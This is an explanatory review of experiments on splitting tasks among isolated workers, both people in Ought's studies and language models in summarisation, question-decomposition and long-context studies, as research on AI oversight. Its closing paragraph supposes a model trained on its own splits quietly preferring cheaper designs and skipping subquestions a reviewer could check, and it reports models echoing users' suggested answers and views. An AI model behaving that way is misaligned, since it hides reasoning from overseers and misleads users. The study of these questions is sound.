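Ought also built Mosaic, a web application in which people answer questions by asking subquestions, and each person sees one workspace at a time. In late 2018, Ought held seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI and similar organisations. In all but one session, they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, usually with 90 seconds per workspace.

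The participants finished only a few of the questions. One person can answer such a question in five to ten minutes, but the tree needed at least one or two hours, which is 6 to 24 times as long. The difference in total working time is even larger if several people were working throughout. Ought still felt confident that the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and more time. Overall, it found that splitting up the work seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and it expected that these sessions hadn't reached the hardest part of the problem.

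Participants complained that working against a 90-second clock made them frantic, which may have made the task harder than isolation alone would. In response, Ought came to prefer limits on text, such as 400 characters in and out of each workspace. It also introduced "oracles", participants with full background information and unlimited time, who answered the subquestions that everyone expected a tree to manage so that the others could work on the doubtful parts. This is a sensible way to save labour, but somebody has to judge in advance which parts are doubtful, and a question that looks easy to split may still be the wrong one to ask.

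### Judges who can't read the review

By 2019 Ought had switched from asking people to produce answers by splitting questions to asking them to judge answers. *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change. Interesting tasks needed enormous trees of subquestions. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a completed Sudoku. And if experts or trained models can already produce good answers, people don't need to reproduce that skill by combining small pieces of work.

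In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what the writer of a music review thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters, far less than the review. Two experts, one honest and one trying to mislead the judge, had read the whole review and proposed different answers. The judge could ask up to six questions, and both experts answered each one. A different judge then used the same method to decide which of the two answers to a question was honest. The experts could argue as they liked, but couldn't lie about what the review said or where a quotation came from.

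These trees grew too large as well. One ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people, and still had no answer to the root question. Ought therefore had the two experts agree to explore a single branch, each conceding to the other on the rest. This makes a game short enough to finish, but it relies on the experts, who have read everything, to find the branch that matters.

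Ought had hoped that players would discover good ways of questioning the experts just by trying to win. Some tactics did emerge, but many worked only for music reviews or exploited the rules. One proposal was for the judge to always ask the experts how to choose between their answers, and then follow that method. This resembles asking for an approach before splitting a task, except that one of the advisers is dishonest. No strategy seemed sufficient by itself. Ought decided that a few people would have to focus on strategies, and that several people should do each subtask and vote, because even skilled participants misread things.

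### Judging an argument one step at a time

The experiment that Ought reported in January 2020 was smaller and easier to measure. An expert read a complete film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true. In the fullest version, the argument had several subclaims, each backed by quotations from the review. Another expert chose further quotations to undermine each step.

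Each judge saw one step of an argument. Some saw a subclaim and its quotations, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. At least four people judged each step. The method accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed.

This rule guards against bad arguments, but it also rejects some good ones. If a sound step passes 90 per cent of the time, a sound argument with four steps passes only about 66 per cent of the time.

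As a baseline, judges also saw claims with no argument at all. Their median estimate was 50 per cent for true and false claims alike, and when they had to choose, they were right about 20 of the 51 claims. So they couldn't simply guess from the wording. With arguments to examine, they did better:

| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
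| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims, each with its own quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The table overstates how well the method worked, because Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the judgements. It looked for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80 per cent of the accepted claims true. Judges disagreed widely about the same steps, so the choice of pass marks strongly affected the results. If a step passes when the median judgement is above 75 per cent, accuracy for the fullest arguments falls to 55 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for rejecting every claim.

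The experiment shows that people who see only one step can sometimes catch a bad argument. The table doesn't show that the extra layer of subclaims helped, because the difference between the last two rows is small and some judges in the last row could read up to 600 characters, compared with 400 in the row above.

### What the judges were missing

To study the errors, Ought used a different pass mark, under which the judges accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. For eight of the nine false claims, the judges did not notice that some key evidence was missing. Eight of the nine also contained steps that were too complicated.

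One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". From these quotations alone, the claim looks more likely true than false. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and the review mentions that one of them is a college graduate, but no short quotation is enough to disprove the claim. In some cases like this, a 300-character quotation would have been enough, but the limit was 200. In others, the relevant remarks were scattered across a 5,000-character review.

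The expert who chose the opposing quotations had read the whole review and knew which mistake the judge was about to make, but still couldn't convey the point in the space available. A parent in HCH rarely knows this much when choosing what context to send.

One claim was that a reviewer was glad that the political statement of a film banned in China had spread around the world. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. None of them showed that the politics was what pleased the reviewer, who in fact cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. More space for quotations wouldn't have helped, because the opposing expert could reply only with quotations from the review, and these couldn't point out the gap between the subclaims and the claim. Ought proposed letting experts object in their own words, which would probably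 help more.

Judges who worked on isolated pieces also missed good evidence. They rejected twelve true claims, and for six of these the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. One review describes a woman who puts up with a racist at work, a driver whose truck belches smoke, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. No single sentence shows that the reviewer likes the film, but the whole paragraph does. Ought thought larger trees might handle such cases. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments also contributed to eight of the twelve rejections.

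This was easier than what a node in HCH has to do. Ought employees who had read the whole review chose the claims and split up the arguments, following instructions to pick claims that suited an argument of this size. The judges only checked the pieces, so this did not show whether people who had not read the review could decide what to ask about it.

Ought planned further experiments with deeper arguments and longer texts. In a comment on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), Wei Dai asked whether it was the last report, since he could find nothing more recent. He didn't think the results were very conclusive.

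### More documents for each worker

*Dropping the Baton* (Li, Manns and colleagues, 2019) varied how much of the original material people saw, which Ought didn't do with its judges. The study used 325 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They had to find the target of a fictional terrorist attack from 15 documents, ten relevant and five deliberately misleading. They worked in stages, from choosing relevant documents to writing up the solution, and each stage used the results of the one before. Everyone knew the names of the four terrorists and the time of the attack, but some workers saw one item at a time, some saw three, and others saw all of them.

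Workers who saw one document at a time kept seven of the ten relevant documents. They threw out two that referred to the terrorists by aliases, because another document explained the aliases. They also threw out the one about the New York Stock Exchange, which was the terrorists' target. Workers who saw three documents kept nine, and workers who saw all 15 kept all ten.

However, the workers who saw all the documents also kept four of the five misleading ones, twice as many as those who saw one at a time. One worker connected a phone call from the Netherlands with some Dutch passports that belonged to a different crime. At the next stage, where workers had to pull out the important facts, more context did more harm than good. Workers with one document each ignored none of the relevant documents, those with three ignored three in total, and those with the whole set ignored five.

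No group that relied on earlier workers' results found the target. Li and colleagues noticed that most workers assumed those results were correct, whereas experts usually check them against the raw material. Workers who were given a perfect set of evidence for the last stage wrote complete and coherent explanations.

The comparison is rough, because only three people judged all 15 documents at the first stage and many workers made little effort. But the pattern makes sense, because whether a document matters depends on the other documents, so seeing them helps people judge it. Copying facts out of a document mostly doesn't require that context, and the extra reading gets in the way. A tree that gave every node the same amount of context would therefore be wrong for one of the two tasks.

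### Summaries up, ratings down

Verroios and Bernstein (2014), in *Context Trees*, tried to give crowd workers a view of a whole text without making anyone read all of it. One of their tests used a 4,193-word detective story, cut into 29 passages. In the story, two police officers are accused of leaving a man to die in a fire. One says he was cold when she touched him, and the other says he was still warm. At the end, we learn that he was already dead. One officer had been touching a hot wall and the other had been handling snow, so the same skin felt different to each. Somebody who reads only the passage with the snow has no reason to think that it explains the contradiction.

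Workers first summarised about four passages each and voted on the best summaries. Others combined the summaries three at a time, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole story. New workers then each read the summaries on the path from the whole story down to one part, and rated the most important event in each section of that part. The system scaled the ratings so that no passage could count for more than the section it belonged to.

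Verroios and Bernstein compared the results with rankings by four experienced freelancers who had read the whole story. Like the freelancers, the workers with summaries put the passage about the snow among the five most important. For short lists of top passages, the method was on average about 50 per cent more precise than workers who rated four neighbouring passages without any context. For a 104-minute film, it was three to four times as precise on lists of up to eight scenes. Its picks for the film's six most important scenes were not statistically significantly different in precision from those of paid workers who had watched the whole film. But on the story, people who had read all of it did better than the method.

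The overall summary alone was almost as useful as the full method for the story, but it left out too much for the film. This suggests that one description of the larger task can be enough when the task is small, but that a larger task needs a description at every level.

A tree like HCH could copy the method. The transit analyst would combine the first replies into a summary and send it back down, and the child comparing costs would then learn that the tunnel needs a reinforced lining. Even a node ten levels down could read the ten summaries above it in four minutes if each were 100 words long. The method is weakest on the way up, because whoever writes a summary has to decide what to keep before knowing how the rest of the work will turn out. If the first-level summary omits the lining, the summaries sent back down can't restore it.

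Rating the film this way cost $210, compared with $60 for workers without context and $80 for workers who watched the whole film. The method therefore makes sense only for material that no single person could get through, and the film and the story weren't like that. The workers were also given a fixed question, how important each passage is, so they never had to work out what to ask.

### The argument from companies

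The critic of HCH who passed on the account of the relay was glad that Ought ran the experiment, but thinks anyone who had worked at a company could have predicted the result. In the critic's experience, a product designer who knows what users want and can program does far better than a designer who can't program working with an engineer who doesn't understand the designer. The same goes for an honest mortgage salesman and a customer who knows nothing about mortgages. Businesses would profit greatly from a general way to combine such people's knowledge, and the critic sees no sign that anyone has found one. The engineer who worked on lasers drew a similar lesson from technical projects.

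Companies divide difficult work among teams, with one designing a car's battery and another its steering. But those teams know they are building a car and can talk to one another, so their success doesn't show that people could complete difficult work by answering isolated questions.

One researcher gave three reasons to expect a tree of AI agents to do better than human organisations. The simplest was that copies of one agent want the same thing and have no office politics. The critic replied that most people in real bureaucracies are honestly trying to help, and that start-ups of about 20 people with basically aligned goals still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another commenter found this hard to reconcile with economics, because standard theories of why markets and firms waste effort assume that people have different interests. Without that assumption, the theories don't explain why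 large firms exist instead of everyone working as an independent contractor. This commenter asked why shared goals and unlimited free labour wouldn't be enough.

The critic answered that much of the difficulty comes from finding things out, which people have to do whatever their aims. For example, a buyer can learn from a price how much trouble a request will cause, which is useful even between people with the same aims. A third participant described a shared house early in the COVID-19 pandemic, where the residents had spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus, and most of the negotiation stopped. They had trusted each other to be honest both before and after the change. The commenter who had appealed to economics accepted the example, but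 pointed out that selfish people would also have distorted the figures, and that a tree can do a lot of detailed work.

The critic seems to be right about shared goals. In the earlier scoring example, the parent lost 4 points even though it had exactly the same goal as the child. Free labour could make a lot of investigation possible, but it doesn't increase how much one node can read. Prices won't always help either. The charge worked in the house because the residents knew their own plans and could measure every risk in the same unit. Before a price could help, a node reporting on soft ground would have to know that the cost of a tunnel lining matters to another node.

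The researcher also argued that a company has to train each new employee, whereas a tree's developers could refine a way of working once and give it to every copy. The critic accepted this, but said that if so much depends on it, proposals should focus on it and somebody should test it on people now. Ought's experience partly fits this idea. Good strategies were hard to find and didn't emerge on their own when many people each played a little, so finding one with a small team and copying it could be an advantage.

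Size is the most speculative reason for optimism. If each agent asks two subquestions, 100 rounds of iterated amplification approximate a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10³⁰) agents, which might use methods that no human organisation could. The critic objected that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend almost any scheme by supposing that things change at enormous scale. The researcher agreed that size is a reason for optimism only if each larger group does at least slightly better than a smaller one.

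The relay doesn't settle this disagreement, because the researcher had expected it to go badly. Before anyone played, the researcher predicted that one hard problem would take more than 50 times as long in relay as alone, requiring over 1,500 players, and thought that somebody might eventually ignore the notes and solve an easier problem. The researcher would have been significantly more hopeful about 30-minute turns. A more informative experiment would give a permanent team turns of that length, let it refine one way of working, and then test whether twice as many people using that method can solve problems the original team couldn't.

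## What happened when language models worked on isolated pieces?

Language models are convenient for this kind of experiment because researchers can send a model the same question thousands of times, change only the accompanying text, and compare the answers. Each request, or call, starts with no memory of the others, so it is about as isolated as a node in weak HCH. But in several of the main experiments the researchers split the task themselves, which left the models few chances to ask a wrong question.

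### Splits that somebody had already worked out

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues used five toy problems, each with a known way to split it. In one, a table gives a value of −1, 0 or 1 for every string of six binary digits. A question might be to find the sum of the values of all strings that match 0xx1xx, where each x can be either digit. The hand-written algorithm replaces the first x with 0 and then with 1, which creates two smaller questions, and adds their answers.

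The algorithm that generated the questions had no access to the whole table, although the model in training did. The algorithm could only look up single entries, and it always got the true value. Its isolation did no harm, because 0xx1xx splits into 00x1xx and 01x1xx whatever the table contains. The transit analyst, by contrast, has to know who pays the running costs before choosing a question.

The algorithm also caught some bad answers. To measure the distance between two points in a network, it queried which point came first on the route, and returned "?" if that point wasn't next to the start. There were no bad questions to catch, because the researchers had written the rules that generated the questions.

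### Summaries of summaries

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) moved from toy problems to whole books, mostly novels, averaging more than 100,000 words. It used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. Paid labellers wrote and compared summaries for single steps of this process, and the model learned from their work. Reading a whole book took a labeller more than 12 hours, so judging summaries of whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

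A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so with each call the researchers gave the model as many summaries of the preceding text as would fit, taken from the same level of the tree. This helped in early tests. Giving the model the earlier text itself worked less well because so little of it fit.

This passes context from one branch to the next, but only in the order of the book. A node summarising an early chapter still has no information about which details will matter later, and Wu and colleagues thought this could be a problem with mystery novels. They also worried that the summaries might miss themes that build up from many small details, each too minor for a chapter summary.

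Labellers read 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of them. They gave more than 5 per cent of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, and more than 15 per cent a score of 5. On average, though, the model did much worse than people. Its summaries often read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, as the rest of the chapter makes clear. The model had only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage.

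The labellers would have had trouble catching such a mistake because the researchers told them to judge each summary only against the text that the model had received. One level up, that text would include the marriage proposal, so a summary that repeated it would count as accurate. Wu and colleagues would have liked labellers to check the original book when summaries looked confusing, but decided against it because the model's context was short and checking would have meant more work for labellers.

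A small experiment in the paper's appendix is more encouraging. For each question about a book or film, the researchers added the question to every call in the tree, with an instruction to answer it or else summarise whatever was relevant. They judged that the final text correctly answered 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 of 100 for ordinary summaries made without the question. This is direct evidence that telling every node the purpose can help a lot, but it comes from one small sample that the researchers marked themselves. The method also requires running the whole tree again for each new question.

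### When the model writes the questions

Wu and colleagues left open whether a model could learn to choose how to split the task. Ought had already tried something like this in 2019 with the earlier model GPT-2. Its system split questions such as "Which school that Sir Ernest Rutherford attended has the latest founding date?", looked up each part on Google, and combined the results. It answered about 30 per cent of the questions correctly.

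By 2023 a stronger model could work on isolated pieces fairly well. *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning* reports experiments in which a model related to Anthropic's Claude 1.3 answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions, on subjects from school science to common misconceptions. In one version, the model wrote subquestions, answered each in a separate context, revised the remaining ones in light of the answers, and then chose an option. In another, it wrote and answered the subquestions in a single context, where it could see the original question.

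| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answering at once, after seeing worked examples | 79.7% |
| Subquestions, each answered in a separate context | 81.8% |
| Subquestions, all answered in one context | 85.6% |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning in one context | 86.0% |

Accuracy was 3.8 percentage points lower with separate contexts, a difference of about 46 of the 1,200 questions. Missing context probably caused some of this drop. The model had instructions never to write "the teacher" without explaining which teacher, because somebody else would see each subquestion alone. It sometimes left such references unexplained anyway, got no useful answer, and asked the same question again. But the two versions also differed in other ways, such as whether the model planned its subquestions as a list or wrote them one at a time, so the whole gap can't be attributed to isolation.

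A model call could return "Unknown" when it lacked the context to answer a question such as "What is the dog's name?" This helps with questions that obviously can't stand alone, but not with clear questions that are beside the point. In one example, the model had to say when people should watch out for vampires, and one option was that they needn't, because vampires aren't real. The model asked what folklore said about when vampires are active and whether the moon affects them, got definite answers, and chose "in dark places".

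The instructions at the final step described the subanswers as carefully selected for accuracy and told the model to defer to them "on all matters", so nothing at that step would have encouraged it to reconsider. More context might not have helped either, since the version with a single context also chose a wrong option, "at night".

Isolation did help when the user suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 29.1 points when the model answered subquestions in one context, but by only 9.2 when it used separate contexts, because most calls never saw the suggestion. In a related test, isolation also made the model less inclined to echo a user's political or philosophical opinions. The researchers suspected that this was due to lost context rather than greater independence, because the model had failed to write subquestions that conveyed the user's views.

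### Compounding error and missing context

A tree can also fail when every node has all the information it needs. If each step has a small chance of error and later steps build on earlier ones, a long computation will usually end in a wrong answer. This compounding error needs a different remedy from missing context, because rerunning a call can correct a random slip but can't supply a vital fact that the call lacks.

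A test by the research group EleutherAI shows compounding error almost in isolation. GPT-3 had to evaluate nested expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6, writing out each step. All the steps were in one context, so the model always had access to the complete expression.

| Depth of nesting | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Expected if each level succeeded as often as the first |
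|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 66.4% | 66.4% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 17.2% | 29.2% |

Writing out the steps greatly improved accuracy, but accuracy still fell with depth, and missing context can't be the reason. Mistakes at a constant rate would account for much of the fall, as the last column shows using a simple calculation rather than experimental results. The rest is probably due to harder steps. At depth 3, 46 per cent of the responses were malformed, mostly because of bracket errors.

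EleutherAI also tried functions defined in terms of other functions, with separate calls to split each problem and to combine the results. Accuracy fell more steeply, from 22.0 per cent at depth 1 to 5.7 at depth 2 and 0.9 at depth 3. But the number of calls also multiplies at each level, so this doesn't show that separate calls caused the steeper fall. On harder word problems, where GPT-3 had no fixed procedure for deciding what to work out, it got at most 22.5 per cent, hardly better than guessing among five options.

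Later models could take in far more text, up to 128,000 tokens, which is about the length of a novel. This might have made splitting unnecessary, but models also became less accurate as the text grew. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, set out to separate this kind of confusion from the damage that splitting does. In their setup, workers each read one chunk of a text and a manager combines their replies. They write the share of the ideal score that the system keeps as a product:

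share kept = task × merging × workers

The "task" factor is the best score anyone could reach from perfect replies about each chunk, as a share of the ideal score. "Merging" is the share of that best score that the actual manager achieves with perfect replies, and "workers" is the share of the manager's score that remains once the workers make mistakes. If the three factors were 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80, the system would keep about 68 per cent of the ideal score. Better workers could raise the 0.80, but even perfect workers and merging could not lift the total above 90 per cent. Missing context sets this limit, which depends on what the workers are allowed to send back.

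The researchers couldn't measure the factors directly, so they varied the size of the chunks. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on texts of 128,000 tokens:

| Tokens per call | Look up a value in a list | Find, say, the 2nd smallest number | Name a hidden character in a script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 47% | 4% |
| 4,000 | 99% | 50% | 5% |
| 16,000 | 100% | 57% | 7% |
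| 64,000 | 91% | 39% | 17% |
| 128,000 (no splitting) | 15% | 9% | 18% |

Splitting helped a lot on the two tasks with lists. With chunks of 16,000 tokens, Llama beat GPT-4o, a stronger model, which found the right number 33 per cent of the time when it read the whole list. When the task was to name a character, however, accuracy rose as each call saw more of the script. The clues lie in how people talk to and about each other throughout it.

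Xu and colleagues treat the character task as a case where lost context is the main cause of error. The trend for Llama supports them, but less strongly than it seems to, because the model was wrong 82 per cent of the time even with the whole script, so most of its failures had some other cause. GPT-4o mini scored between 12 and 18 per cent across all chunk sizes and 19 per cent without splitting. Overlapping neighbouring chunks by 1,000 tokens did not change Llama's score on this task, as one would expect if the clues are far apart.

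### A wrong question that the system could catch

The number task shows how a manager can fail by asking its workers the wrong question. Suppose the list is 3, 8, 9, 5, 6, 7, and two workers get three numbers each. If the manager takes the obvious approach and passes on the original question, "What is the 2nd smallest number?", the workers correctly reply 8 and 6. The right answer for the whole list is 5, which the manager can't work out from those replies.

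In Xu and colleagues' system, a planner model reads the original task and writes the instructions for the other models. In this example, it asked each worker for the two smallest numbers in its part. One worker returned 3 and 8 and the other returned 5 and 6, which is enough to find the second-smallest number overall, 5. The planner's instructions gave clearly better results than simple ones that had each worker solve its part in isolation.

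The planner can also try its instructions on practice problems, look at the ones that went wrong, and revise them. This gives it a way to detect a wrong question, which none of the earlier experiments had. It works because the practice problems come with correct answers, which iterated amplification is supposed to do without.

The planner also sometimes wrote poor instructions. One sample task asks how people most likely plan to dress for a graduation and gives four options. The planner told each worker to look only for details relevant to "one specific option", without saying which. A worker whose chunk contained strong evidence for two options might discard the evidence for one of them, and every worker might pick the same option. Even if the workers followed the instruction perfectly, the manager would never see what they had left out.

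### A million steps without an error

Later work has largely dealt with compounding error in cases where the question is right and the context complete. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, this takes 1,048,575 moves. Each move had a separate call, which received the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position.

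Several calls voted on each move, and a move won when it was three votes ahead of any other. If each call is right with probability p, a winner needs a lead of k votes, and there are s steps, then the chance of finishing without an error is

[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

If a call gets one move in 1,000 wrong, the chance of a perfect run without voting is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶. Requiring the winning move to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35 per cent, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9 per cent. These figures assume that errors are independent and that, in the worst case, all wrong votes go to the same rival move. In the actual run, GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, made every move correctly.

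The weak point was the assumption that the model's errors were independent. One move took 18 rounds of voting, so some positions evidently confused the model repeatedly. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding replies that were badly formatted or unusually long. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 per cent of the time, perhaps because a model that needs so many tokens for one move has already become confused.

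Each isolated call had the strategy, the position and the last move, which together determine the right move. The researchers supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step in order to separate carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one. They describe how to automatically find good ways to split a task as an open question.

Voting would not have exposed a bad plan. One well-known strategy is to move the smallest disc one peg to the right on every other turn, going from the third peg back to the first, and to make the only legal move with another disc in between. Like the strategy in the experiment, this works for any even number of discs. With 21 discs, it builds the tower on the second peg instead of the third, even if every call follows the rule correctly and every vote is unanimous. In the same way, extra solvers can agree on the answer to a wrong question. Anyone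 can see at the end of this puzzle that the tower is on the wrong peg, but it might take thirty years of accounts to show that a plan for a transit system was bad.

### Experiments that are still missing

None of these experiments measured how often a model asks a clear question whose correct answer misleads it. The 2023 experiments came closest, since the model chose its own questions, but the researchers described bad subquestions only in general terms and didn't count them. Counting them would require pairs of problems, like the two transit cities, in which the same subquestion is right for one problem and wrong for the other. With a few hundred such pairs, researchers could record how often every child answered correctly and the parent still chose the wrong design.

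Testing different remedies on the same problems could show which one works. One group of child calls would get only the question. The other groups would each get one addition: the question's purpose, the chain of questions above it, or a pointer to the parent's workspace. One model would get the whole file, to show how many failures were unrelated to splitting. Each call would run several times, so that random errors weren't mistaken for effects of missing context. Wu and colleagues made one such comparison when they added the question to every call, but they tried only one remedy, on tasks where a program had determined the split.

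The effect of training a model on the results of splits it chose itself is also unknown. Christiano and colleagues trained a model over many rounds, with splits that were known to be right. The 2023 experiments let a model choose the splits, but didn't train it on the results. Doing both could make a bad habit hard to see, because a model that had learned to prefer whichever design is cheaper to build might answer without subquestions for a reviewer to check.
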